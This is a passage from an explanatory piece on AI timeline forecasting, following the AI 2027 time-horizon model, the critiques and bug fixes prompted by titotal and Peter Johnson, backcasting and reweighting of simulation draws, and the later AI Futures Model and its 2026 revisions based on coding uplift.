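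5. Add about 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough.
6. Shorten the total to allow for AI's help with research. AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start, and by 8.5 (Lifland) or 5.5 (Jurkovic) when the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of all progress, so the other half keeps its old speed.
7. Subtract about 1.2 months, because companies have better models internally than the ones they release.

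The median values can be worked through by hand.

| | Lifland, constant doubling time | Lifland, shrinking doubling time | Jurkovic, constant | Jurkovic, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 16.3 | 16.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Months of doubling | 73 | 37 | 45 | 29 |
| With cost and speed added | 77 | 41 | 49 | 33 |
| After AI speeds up research | 40 | 21 | 29 | 20 |
| Arrival, counting from April 2025 | July 2028 | December 2026 | August 2027 | November 2026 |

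Across all his draws, Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027. Their final forecasts, which allowed for factors outside the model, had medians of 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Lifland also gave more weight to a second method, benchmarks and gaps. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, then adds the months needed to cross a list of remaining gaps, such as working in large codebases. With his parameters, this method's median was December 2028.

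Lifland thought that a coder able to do six months of real work would be enough. He raised the requirement to 10 years because METR's tasks come with clearer instructions and feedback than real work, and because the people who timed the tasks were not always experts. Jurkovic's requirement is 80 times lower. In the draws with shrinking doubling times, this difference moves the last doubling by only eight months.

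### What a superexponential trend does

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. A superexponential trend grows faster than that, and many curves fit the description. The one in the model multiplies the doubling time by 0.9 after each doubling. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third 3.6, and so on. The time taken by n doublings, starting from a first doubling of length T, is

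T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks to zero, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is 10T, ten times as long as the first. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028, even if AI does not help with research. An infinite horizon means that the AI succeeds at 80% of tasks, however long they would take a human.

Peter Johnson, a commenter on the forecast who reran the code, found that this assumption made a large share of the results almost independent of the starting point. If AI could do only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025, instead of 15-minute tasks, Lifland's requirement would be 52 doublings away instead of 16. By the formula, the wait would grow from 73 months to 234 if the doubling time were constant, but only from 37 months to just under 45 if each doubling took less time than the last.

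So 40 to 45% of the draws arrive within ten times the first doubling time, T, regardless of what AI can do today. That limit is 25 to 90 months across the 80% interval for T, and AI's help with research shortens it. If 45% of the draws arrive by then, the median depends only on when the fastest few of the remaining draws arrive.

The overall median depends somewhat on the starting horizon. A run that started from 15 nanoseconds put it at 2035, with a peak in mid-2026. Lifland at first cited the range of medians, 2027 to 2035, as evidence that the starting horizon mattered. But the two starting points differ by a factor of 60 billion, and he soon accepted that a noticeable chance of superhuman coders within a year or two made no sense for an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon. He wrote that he had in effect fixed the speed-up to the current horizon.

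His group later answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. They think a doubling's difficulty depends on the length of the tasks, so the whole curve should shift to the right. On this view, an AI with a 15-nanosecond time horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a sensible fix, but the published code did not include it.

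### Running the curves backwards

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of the tests was a backcast, which runs the simulation backwards from its starting date and compares the result with existing measurements. Lifland and Jurkovic had not done this before publishing the model.

The multiplier for AI-assisted research failed first. When extended into the past, it fell below 1, reaching about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down. But Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

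The model also fit past time horizons poorly. Because simulated research was much slower in the past, the curves with shrinking doubling times flattened quickly when run backwards and lay far above the horizons METR had measured for early models. The curves with a constant doubling time came closer, though titotal didn't find that fit strong either. AI's help with research bent these curves upwards, so they were not really exponential in calendar time, and Lifland later relabelled them to make this clear.

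The critique also covered a graph that many more people had seen than the simulation model itself, first in *AI 2027* and then on social media. The graph showed a superexponential curve passing neatly through METR's points, but no simulation had produced that curve. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the simulation model used 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest AI models, and its first version showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

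Lifland's group apologised and, when they checked the graph, found that a bug had given the curve a different shape from the one the caption described. They also argued that the mistake had made their case look weaker, because the graph's horizons for 2025 were higher than those on the model's typical path. New AI systems released that year would have looked more favourable to short timelines if compared with the model's actual output.

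### Six curves through the same points

METR had only 11 data points in the spring of 2025. titotal fitted two different curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the model's superexponential, without AI's help with research, and the best fit had a first doubling of 4.6 months with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. The other curve was

horizon = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

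where t is the time in years since the simulation starts. This trend also speeds up, but the doubling time never reaches zero. The two are almost indistinguishable on the past data. The first becomes infinite after about 4.6 years, before 2030. At the start of 2030 the second is at a horizon of several months.

titotal then drew six curves, each with a story that would justify it, and read off when each reached the two forecasters' requirements.

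| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential with AI's help, at Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling time at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| The curve in the formula above | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
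| Fast growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of the six. Several fit only if the reader accepts a reason for ignoring some of the points, for example that the earliest models were too weak for their horizons to mean anything, or that a new training method started a faster trend in 2024. METR itself had warned that the recent pace might be a one-time boost.

Lifland's group liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog, but they disagreed with titotal about what to do next. titotal concluded that a model should have strong conceptual support or a tested fit to data before anyone bases decisions on it, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people cannot avoid betting on some timeline. He argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is acting on a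 view about AI even if they refuse to put a number on it. He thinks an imperfect model combined with intuition is a better basis for such decisions than intuition alone.

### What changed, and by how much

Two rounds of changes moved Lifland's median. He made the first in May in response to Johnson, before titotal's critique appeared. Titotal's backcast prompted the second, which the group described in its full reply at the end of 2025.

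| Version of the time horizon model, Lifland's parameters | Median arrival |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 |
| May 2025 | February 2029 |
| May version with the research multiplier corrected | November 2029 |

By the group's count, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Of the 18 months in the May update, 13 came from modelling research differently. The new version assumed, as Davidson's model does, that each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress, so progress gets harder as research accumulates. Another five months came from changing when the horizon's doubling times start to shrink. In the new version, only 25% of draws begin with shrinking doubling times, and the chance that shrinking has begun rises as the horizon grows, eventually to about 90% by titotal's reading of the code. The remaining changes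 were small and partly cancelled out. Lifland also made the rate of shrinking uncertain, which had been exactly 10% in every draw.

Both of the larger changes were revised judgements about the equations. Neither used past horizons to decide between draws.

The correction to the multiplier did come from comparing the model with the past. Lifland had meant the gain from AI to grow by a constant factor as research advanced, from 10% (a multiplier of 1.1) to 750% (a multiplier of 8.5), which would put it at about 87% halfway. The code instead made the multiplier itself grow by a constant factor, so it was 3.06 halfway instead of 1.87. Going back in time, the multiplier in the intended version can't fall below 1, because a gain that shrinks by a constant factor never becomes negative.

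At Lifland's median values, the faulty version shortens the wait to about 52% of what it would be without AI's help, and the corrected version shortens it to about 65%. In the full simulation, the group found that the difference changed the median by nine months.

Reweighting could not have revealed this mistake, because every draw used the faulty formula. The backcast revealed it because titotal looked at a quantity with an obvious lower limit.

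To check the corrected version, the group collected estimates from six people, including Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, of how much AI was speeding up research at various past dates. The corrected curve fell roughly within the range of those estimates. This check compared one set of judgements with another, because nobody had measured the speed-up directly.

Lifland conceded several other points. The group withdrew an argument that the shrinking delay between training and release supported a superexponential trend, since titotal had shown that the shrinking delay was, if anything, evidence against one. They agreed that the RE-Bench stage of the second method had little purpose. They paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. They also added a warning to the top of the forecast, originally published as *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

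### The defence of shrinking doublings

Lifland kept the superexponential trend. By December he thought 45% had been too low, although his overall timelines had become longer.

Lifland's main argument starts from METR's definition of a horizon, which is based on how long tasks take humans. An AI that was better than humans at every coding task would succeed on tasks of any human length, so its horizon would be infinite. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon can't keep growing by a constant number of doublings per order of magnitude of effective compute, because it would then always be finite. Lifland expects the trend to bend upward well before the horizon becomes infinite.

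This doesn't show that the bend has begun. METR's horizons depend on absolute success rates, and even very capable systems might fail more than 20% of the time on sufficiently long tasks, which would keep the 80% horizon finite. The April forecast raised this objection in a footnote, but by December the group considered that outcome less likely.

His other argument is that long projects depend on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, whereas very short tasks depend on specialised knowledge. An AI that can manage a one-month project may therefore need to learn little more to manage a two-month one. In the model, going from one month to two takes 63% as long as going from one working day to two. titotal doubted this argument because current systems learn from examples, and the internet has many worked examples of short tasks but few of year-long ones.

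Lifland checked the curve against his intuition by estimating how hard doublings would be at different time horizons, without looking at what his estimates implied for the model. The estimates suggested that the curve shrinks doublings too quickly at short horizons compared with long ones. He expected the strong speed-up to begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. The group tried other formulas but found none that was as simple and fitted better, so it kept the old one for the successor model it released that December.

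Johnson also objected that the same evidence was being used to support two assumptions. METR's doubling time had fallen from 7 months to 3.5, and the forecast cited this as a reason to expect shrinking doublings. But the model also assumes that AI is already speeding up research, which would shorten the doubling time on its own. Lifland answered that these are separate effects and that a model should include both. They are separate, but a single observed acceleration cannot be full evidence for both. In December the group said it relied mainly on the conceptual arguments.

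### Would reweighting have removed the fast futures?

titotal's backcast suggests an obvious next step. If the superexponential curves missed the past so badly, a forecaster could give each draw a weight according to how well it reproduces the old horizons, and the earliest arrivals would presumably lose most of their weight. Nobody appears to have published this calculation for the 2025 draws, but a rough version needs only two old measurements.

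METR's 80% horizon was about 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, and 8 seconds for GPT-3.5, from March 2022. These are 8.8 and 6.8 doublings below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in February 2025. Suppose the error on each is one doubling, to cover measurement noise and unevenness in real progress. As in the nine-draw example, each point's likelihood is calculated from how far the curve misses it, here measured in doublings, and the two likelihoods are multiplied. Lifland's median values give the following results.

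| Curve | Doublings since GPT-3.5 (measured 6.8) | Doublings since GPT-3 (measured 8.8) | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time, faulty multiplier | 6.8 | 10.2 | 0.39 |
| Shrinking doubling time, faulty multiplier | 4.5 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| Constant doubling time, corrected multiplier | 7.9 | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| Shrinking doubling time, corrected multiplier | 5.5 | 7.8 | 0.26 |

In the model as published, the data favour a constant doubling time by about 200 to 1, which agrees with what titotal saw, but with the bug corrected they favour a shrinking one by about 1,700 to 1. The group found the same reversal when it redrew the backcasts, and admitted that the good superexponential fit was mostly luck. Because of the bug, a forecaster who had reweighted the April draws would have given almost no weight to the fast futures.

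The ratio of 1,700 to 1 is also misleading because it compares two single curves, while Lifland's draws don't all have a doubling time of 4.5 months. A constant doubling time of 6 months fits the old points well, and many draws are close to that. A fair comparison averages the likelihood over the whole distribution of doubling times within each shape. With the past multiplier close to 1, as in the corrected version, the average is about 0.08 for constant doubling times and 0.21 for shrinking ones, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of shrinking. Draws with lengthening doubling times get almost no weight. The weight on shrinking doubling times rises from 45% to about 73%.

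Reweighting also changes the doubling times within each group. The average moves to about 6.1 months among draws with a constant doubling time and to about 3.7 months among those with shrinking doublings. If the other values stay at Lifland's medians, the typical arrival date moves from May 2029 to late 2030 for the constant group and from May 2027 to early 2027 for the shrinking group. The old horizons therefore remove futures in which progress is fast now, was equally fast in 2020 and never accelerates, which are not the futures that titotal's critique would lead a reader to expect them to remove.

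Most of the support for shrinking doubling times comes from GPT-3. With GPT-3.5 alone, the ratio drops to about 1.15 to 1, which is practically no evidence. Lifland also gives the oldest models little weight because METR measured them on a separate set of very short tasks. He thinks GPT-3's 80% horizon should count as roughly zero, even though the two-second figure would have helped his case.

The calculation also uses METR's data twice. Lifland and Jurkovic chose the doubling time of 4.5 months by weighing METR's long-run and recent trends, and the recent acceleration was one of their reasons for the 45%. To avoid this, they would have to choose their starting distributions without looking at the horizons, which would be hard to do honestly now that they have seen them.

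A larger problem is that reweighting can only choose among curve shapes already in the simulation. The April model had no curve that speeds up without ever becoming infinite, and none that switches once from a slow exponential to a faster one. The first kind fits the old points about as well as the superexponential does: the likelihoods of titotal's two fitted curves on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a factor of less than 1.2. If both were in the simulation with equal weight, reweighting would leave them nearly equal, and the forecaster would still have to decide between an infinite horizon in 2029 and one of several months.

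New measurements distinguish the two curves slowly at first. In October 2026, eighteen months after the start, titotal's superexponential fit implies an 80% horizon of 3.6 hours and the other curve implies 1.8 hours. A single measurement exactly on one curve, with the same error of one doubling, would favour that curve by only 1.7 to 1. After two years, the horizons are about 14 hours and 4 hours, and the ratio is about 5 to 1. By October 2027 the ratio is about 70 to 1, but METR would need tasks long enough to measure the superexponential curve's horizon of 79 hours.

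## December 2025: matching every simulation to the present in the AI Futures Model

The April 2025 model extrapolated METR's time horizons, then shortened the resulting timelines to account for AI's help with research. Its successor, introduced at the end of December in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), simulates the research itself. An accompanying website lets anyone change the settings and see how the forecast dates change. Like Davidson's model, it simulates how computing power and researchers produce better software, and how better software automates tasks. The AI Futures Project calculates the compute requirement from time horizons separately in each draw, whereas Davidson took it from a distribution based on biology. This calculation makes every simulation match the present.

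The group bases only some of the parameter values on data and calls the others intuitive guesses. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which proposes a model with eight parameters, Thomas Kwa counts 33 in the AI Futures Model.

### From computing power to automated coding

The forecasters write in two series year by year: the leading AI company's computing power and its research staff. Growth in both slows over time. Kwa approximates the compute series after 2030 as doubling yearly at first, with the growth factor falling steadily to 1.25 by 2058. The program splits the compute in fixed shares between training new systems, running experiments and running AI coders. At each time step it then works through this chain:

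1. Multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute.
2. Read off the share of coding tasks that AI can do. This share follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so that it passes 100% at a finite amount of compute.
3. Combine human and AI coders into total coding labour. Tasks replace one another poorly, so the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the total.
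4. Take the square root of that total, because people and programs working side by side duplicate work and wait for each other. Four times as many coders count as twice the labour.
5. Combine coding labour with the compute available for experiments.
6. Multiply by research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. This gives research effort.
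7. Raise software efficiency, and start again.

The formula for combining labour and experiments is

experiment output = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is experiment compute after a discount for its own diminishing returns, L is coding labour after the square root, and α sets how much each counts. The group's median for ρ is about −0.155. With any negative ρ, unlimited coders produce only a limited gain, because the company runs out of compute to test their ideas. How large that limit is remains very uncertain. The group's 90% interval for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

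Software efficiency S then grows according to

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

AI's contribution shrinks at each step of the chain. The group's median guess for late 2025 was that AI made a leading company's coders as productive as 1.8 times as many people without it. (The website initially gave 1.6, a figure from before a late change.) Taking the square root reduces 1.8 to 1.34, and after accounting for experiments, Lifland's median settings give a speed-up of only about 1.1 for software research as a whole.

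### How a time horizon becomes a compute requirement

METR plots time horizons against AI systems' release dates. Calendar time is a poor guide to the future if compute growth slows, so the AI Futures Model plots the horizons against effective compute instead. It takes the effective compute at each date from a simulation run with AI's help switched off, so that only people do research. It then extends the new trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. The effective compute at that point is the draw's compute requirement.

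An example with partly invented numbers shows how much the results depend on the extension. It assumes that the 80% time horizon is now 30 minutes and that effective compute grows by one OOM a year without AI's help. Horizons double every 5.5 months, Lifland's median for the present pace, so each doubling takes 0.46 OOMs of effective compute. Lifland's median for the horizon that an Automated Coder needs was 125 working years, and Kokotajlo's was lower, so the example also uses one year. The table gives four draws.

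| Horizon needed | Each doubling takes | Doublings left | OOMs still needed | Coding uplift one OOM ago | Uplift now | Uplift two OOMs from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | the same time | 12.0 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 1 year | 10% less than the last | 12.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 125 years | the same time | 18.9 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 125 years | 10% less than the last | 18.9 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 6.1 |

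The program computes the uplift columns from the S-shaped curve of automation. The curve must pass through 100% at the requirement and through the level of automation implied by today's uplift at today's effective compute. With the ceiling set at 105%, these two points determine the whole curve. The table uses a simplification from METR's smaller model, in which automated tasks take no time, so automating a share f of the work multiplies output by 1/(1 − f). An uplift of 1.8 then means AI does 44% of coding.

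All four draws have the same present-day horizon, doubling time and uplift, but their distance to an Automated Coder ranges from 3.3 to 8.7 OOMs.

The model uses time horizons only to set this requirement. Other methods could also set it, including the biological anchors that Cotra and Davidson used. The developers wanted to add some of these methods for robustness but ran out of time before the launch.

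### What the program samples and what it solves for

This is per-draw calibration, and the parameters fall into two groups.

| Sampled from the forecaster's distributions | Solved for in each draw |
|---|---|
| Present doubling time, how much easier each doubling gets, horizon an Automated Coder needs | Effective compute that an Automated Coder requires |
| Today's coding uplift | Steepness and position of the automation curve |
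| Growth of software efficiency in 2024, how fast ideas get harder to find | How much software progress a unit of research effort buys |
| How fast AI's research taste improves, gain from unlimited coders | |

The forecasters also correlate some of the sampled values, so in draws where AI's coding improves quickly with effective compute, its research taste tends to improve quickly too.

Reweighting the four draws in the example on today's time horizon would give each a quarter of the weight, so the effective sample size would be four out of four. This would happen only because the program had already used the data to solve for another quantity, although a full effective sample size usually means that the data and the draws agree well. The same would happen with 10,000 draws.

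In the nine-draw example, calibrating to a single benchmark value made every draw arrive in the same year. The AI Futures Model avoids this false certainty by sampling the doubling time and the uplift instead of treating them as known, so its draws spread widely. Because the uplift is sampled, a better measurement of its present value could still favour some draws over others, but it would barely change the arrival date. The compute requirement comes from the horizon, so a draw in which AI already multiplies coders' output by four gets the same requirement as one in which it multiplies it by 1.04. The program fits a flatter curve to the draw with the high uplift. A higher uplift brings the date forward only by speeding up research in the meantime.

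New information about the current horizon can also have little effect on the forecast. Suppose METR finds that today's horizon is an hour rather than half an hour, and the forecaster changes only that value. With constant doublings, the 125-year draw moves 0.46 OOMs closer to an Automated Coder, or five and a half months at one OOM a year. With shrinking doublings, it moves 0.07 OOMs closer, or less than a month. This is a milder form of the insensitivity that Johnson found in the April model. New information about the doubling time matters more. Cutting it from 5.5 months to 4.5 moves the same two draws 1.6 and 0.7 OOMs closer, respectively.

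Data from other dates could separate the draws, since the program matches them only at the present. In the uplift columns, the four draws range from 1.3 to 1.5 one OOM ago, a difference far too small to detect when estimates of the present value run from 1.04 to 4. Two OOMs from now, they range from 2.8 to 9. Kwa reached a similar conclusion about his own model. He would have liked to test it on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably not feasible, because AI had automated very little research before 2025 and the model mainly describes automation.

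Old time horizons are more promising. Reweighting the April draws on the horizons of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 shifted weight between trend shapes. The same calculation would be possible here, because a draw that matches today's horizon and doubling time can still fail to match those of 2020. It would again risk using METR's data twice.

### Why the date moved five years

With every parameter at its median, the new model reaches a superhuman coder, the milestone in the April forecast, in December 2031. The old model reached it in January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the last, or in September 2028 if doublings stayed equally hard. The group compared the new date with January 2027 because the new model's median settings also make each doubling easier. It split the five-year difference as follows.

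| Change | Years later |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 |
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | about 2 |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 |
| Experiment compute as a separate input to research | about 1 |

METR's data accounted for 0.6 years of the one-year shift from parameter estimates. The 80% horizons had risen more slowly than the old median settings predicted. This comparison leaves out the recent strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon, which pointed the other way.

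The two years from AI's weaker help have two causes, neither of which is a new measurement. One is that the old model ignored the fact that ideas get harder to find. Suppose the work of human researchers doubles every year and software efficiency quadruples each year as a result, which corresponds to β = 0.5. If AI then permanently doubled research effort, efficiency in the old model would grow 16-fold a year, and after five years it would be about 1,000 times higher than without AI. With diminishing returns it would be just under four times higher, because a permanent doubling of effort is equivalent to only one extra year of growth in staff.

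The other cause is that the old model moved too quickly from today's small speed-up to the large one expected from a superhuman coder. About half of the excess came from the bug in the research multiplier that titotal's backcast had exposed, and the rest from a curve that the group now considers too optimistic even when implemented correctly. The old dates in the comparison are close to those of the April version, so the two years probably include corrections that Lifland had already started making in May.

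Including experiment compute adds another year to the timeline because the old model counted only people's work as an input to software progress. In the new model, experiments also need compute, so a company with much faster coders still has to wait for chips.

Data on AI's progress therefore directly account for about 0.6 of the five years. Some of the lower projections for compute and staff may also reflect events in 2025, but even if the full year attributed to those projections and the full year attributed to parameters count as evidence, the total is two years out of five. The AI Futures Project also concludes that changes to its modelling moved its views more than new observations did. The yearly figures are rough because, as with Crox's two changes to Davidson's model, each item's share depends on the order of the changes.

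Reweighting the April draws could not have produced this shift, because none of them included research getting harder in this way or chips limiting experiments. Most of the median's move from 2027 to 2031 came from the modelers finding mistakes in their own work, though it is easy to misread as a sign that AI progress disappointed in 2025.

The size of the shift also depends on whose settings the model uses. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo put his shift at about two years, from 2027 to 2029. He wanted data on how much AI was already speeding up research, to compare with what the model implied.

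Both men then adjusted the output by hand. Lifland's settings gave an Automated Coder in late 2030, but his personal median was mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and the chance that companies run short of training data. The April forecast supported this adjustment, because he now thought his own later median had been closer than the model's date. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030, writing that he was mostly deferring to the model over his intuition, which still favoured earlier dates. Each forecaster chose by feel how much weight to give the model, whereas melding, the method from the whale studies, would make that weight explicit.

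### The shape of the trend

In the table of four draws, the largest differences come from whether doublings get easier. Kokotajlo tested this with his own settings and got these dates for an Automated Coder:

| Time horizon trend | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Superexponential | 2029 |
| Exponential, at his median pace | 2034 |
| Exponential, doubling every four months | 2030 |

The top two rows differ only in the shape of the trend, which changes the result by five years, about eight times the shift that the group attributed to new horizon data. In the last row, a faster pace almost makes up for the missing acceleration. Horizons had doubled roughly every four months since 2024.

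The effect is larger for other settings. A user of the website who switched to an exponential trend got 2042, and Kwa found that the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The size of the effect depends partly on the horizon that an Automated Coder needs. In the example above, raising it from 1 year to 125 years adds 3.2 OOMs if doublings stay equally hard, but only 0.7 if they get easier. The shape of the trend therefore affects the forecast much more for someone who thinks, as Lifland does, that an Automated Coder needs a very long horizon.

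Kokotajlo wasn't sure it makes sense to change only the trend's shape. He interprets a horizon as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a person. Under that interpretation the horizon must eventually become infinite, as Lifland had argued, so anyone who insists on an exponential trend needs a different interpretation, and probably a different requirement too.

METR (2026) accepted the argument that growth should become superexponential at some point. But the model depends heavily on how superexponential it will be, and METR thinks there is little evidence about that. Long horizons are also hard to interpret because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a person's job alone for three years, or it might need the usual feedback from a manager, and METR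 has no tasks that would show which.

The recent record is inconclusive too. Horizons had grown faster since 2024, as they would shortly before a superexponential trend takes off. Kokotajlo leaned against that explanation because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, which nobody expects to be superexponential. His alternative explanation was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a system practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies began to scale it up in 2024 from a small base, and they can't keep up that pace once it takes most of the training compute. He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average, though he kept some probability on the superexponential explanation.

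Very different horizon trends can also produce nearly the same forecast. Someone replying to Kwa started from the website's settings, made each doubling only 1% easier than the last, and got an Automated Coder in January 2040. When they restored that setting and instead slowed the present doubling time to 9.5 months, they got one in December 2039. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, followed in March 2044 in the first run and February 2044 in the second. The runs agree because both changes act almost entirely through the compute requirement. If two draws have the same requirement, the path their horizons took makes little difference to the rest of the simulation.

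Kwa responded by dropping time horizons altogether. His model samples the share of AI research that AI could already do in January 2026, from 25% to 50%, and how steeply that share rises with effective compute. The median date by which AI automates 99% of the research is mid-2032. The model is simpler, but it assumes the shape of the curve, and a member of the AI Futures Project thought it gave an implausibly high probability of reaching 99% before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than his model.

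### Filtering the draws for 2027

The group also picked out the draws in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027 and looked at what happens afterwards. This resembles conditioning but uses no data.

The quantity it compared is the strength of the feedback once AI does all the research. Let b be the time that one doubling of AI's contribution to research takes, divided by the time that the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last and progress runs away until it nears some limit. To isolate the effect of better research taste, the group holds compute and coding ability fixed. Suppose taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles. One doubling of taste then needs software efficiency to rise by a factor of 2^(1/m). That rise makes further progress harder through β and easier through better taste, and the net effect is

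b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the group's median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The median b in the *AI 2027* model was about 0.7. In the new model, b is below 1 in 38% of draws and below 0.7 in 17%. Among draws that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have feedback at least as strong as the old model's median.

By Bayes' rule, the rise from 17% to 35% means that a draw with strong feedback is about 2.6 times as likely to produce a superhuman coder in 2027 as a draw without it. One reason is that some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. The other is that the forecasters manually correlated fast improvement in coding with fast improvement in taste.

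The filter uses the same arithmetic as rejection, but nobody has observed a superhuman coder in 2027, so it gives no reason to change the probability of one. It is useful for conditional questions, such as what a company should prepare for if coding automation comes early. In the nine-draw example, a forecaster could keep only the three draws that arrive within six years. Their average distance is 5.3 OOMs, compared with 8 for all nine, and their average growth is 1.33 OOMs a year, compared with 1. This shows her what an early arrival would look like in her model, but gives her no new evidence about how far away the milestone is or how fast compute is growing.

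The filter provides evidence only once 2027 is over. If a superhuman coder has arrived by then, the 35% becomes the model's updated probability of strong feedback. If not, removing the draws that reach the milestone in 2027 changes the probability much less. For example, if those are a tenth of all draws, removing them lowers the probability of strong feedback from 17% to 15%.

Even if automation arrived early, the 35% would partly reflect the correlation the forecasters chose, and Kokotajlo doubts that choice. He suspects that if automation takes longer, progress afterwards will be extremely fast, because so much compute will have accumulated by then and the methods that finally work will use it so wastefully.

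## 2026: new anchors, quarterly revisions and reweighted simulations

After the December launch, the AI Futures Project planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. In the first revision, in April 2026, it reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier.

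Most of the stated causes concern time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, for three reasons. METR had published a revised version of its series, 1.1, with a faster trend. New systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. The forecasters had also reconsidered what the older data points implied. Only the new systems are fresh evidence of progress, because the other two reasons changed how the group read systems that already existed.

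Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an AC needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The group didn't say how much each cause contributed, but the example in the previous section gives a rough estimate. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and leaves out AI's help with research.

| Kokotajlo's settings | Months to an AC, each doubling 10% shorter | Months to an AC, constant doubling time |
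|---|---|---|
| 3 years needed, doubling every 5.5 months | 42 | 75 |
| 3 years needed, doubling every 4 months | 30 | 54 |
| 1 year needed, doubling every 4 months | 29 | 48 |

The faster doubling time accounts for almost 90% of the shift if doublings get easier, and about 75% if they don't. Lifland's forecast supports this, since it moved about as far with no reported change in the horizon he requires. So most of the April revision came from horizon data, although the forecasters chose the new doubling times by hand rather than fitting them.

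### Extrapolating uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still saw "huge weaknesses" in the method in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The main ones are uncertainty about the horizon an AC needs and disagreement over the shape of the trend. The forecasters therefore looked for other anchors, meaning measured trends they can extend to set the compute requirement. They found two, coding uplift and revenue, and prefer uplift.

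Before putting uplift into the full model, they used it in a much simpler one. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus one. If it doubles at a constant pace, the wait is

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from mid-August 2026, that puts AC in May 2028.

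The full model puts the uplift at AC at 32 in the median case. Using 32 instead of 20 as the endpoint adds only three and a half months. With time horizons, moving the endpoint from one working year to 125 adds seven doublings. The main advantage of the new anchor is that people disagree much less about its endpoint.

The other two inputs are harder to estimate. Surveys of Anthropic employees put uplift at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and at 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. Uplift minus one rose twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings, so it doubled every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the forecasters used the date when the trend would have reached its score. This stretches the seven months to about a year and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then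 lengthened this to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

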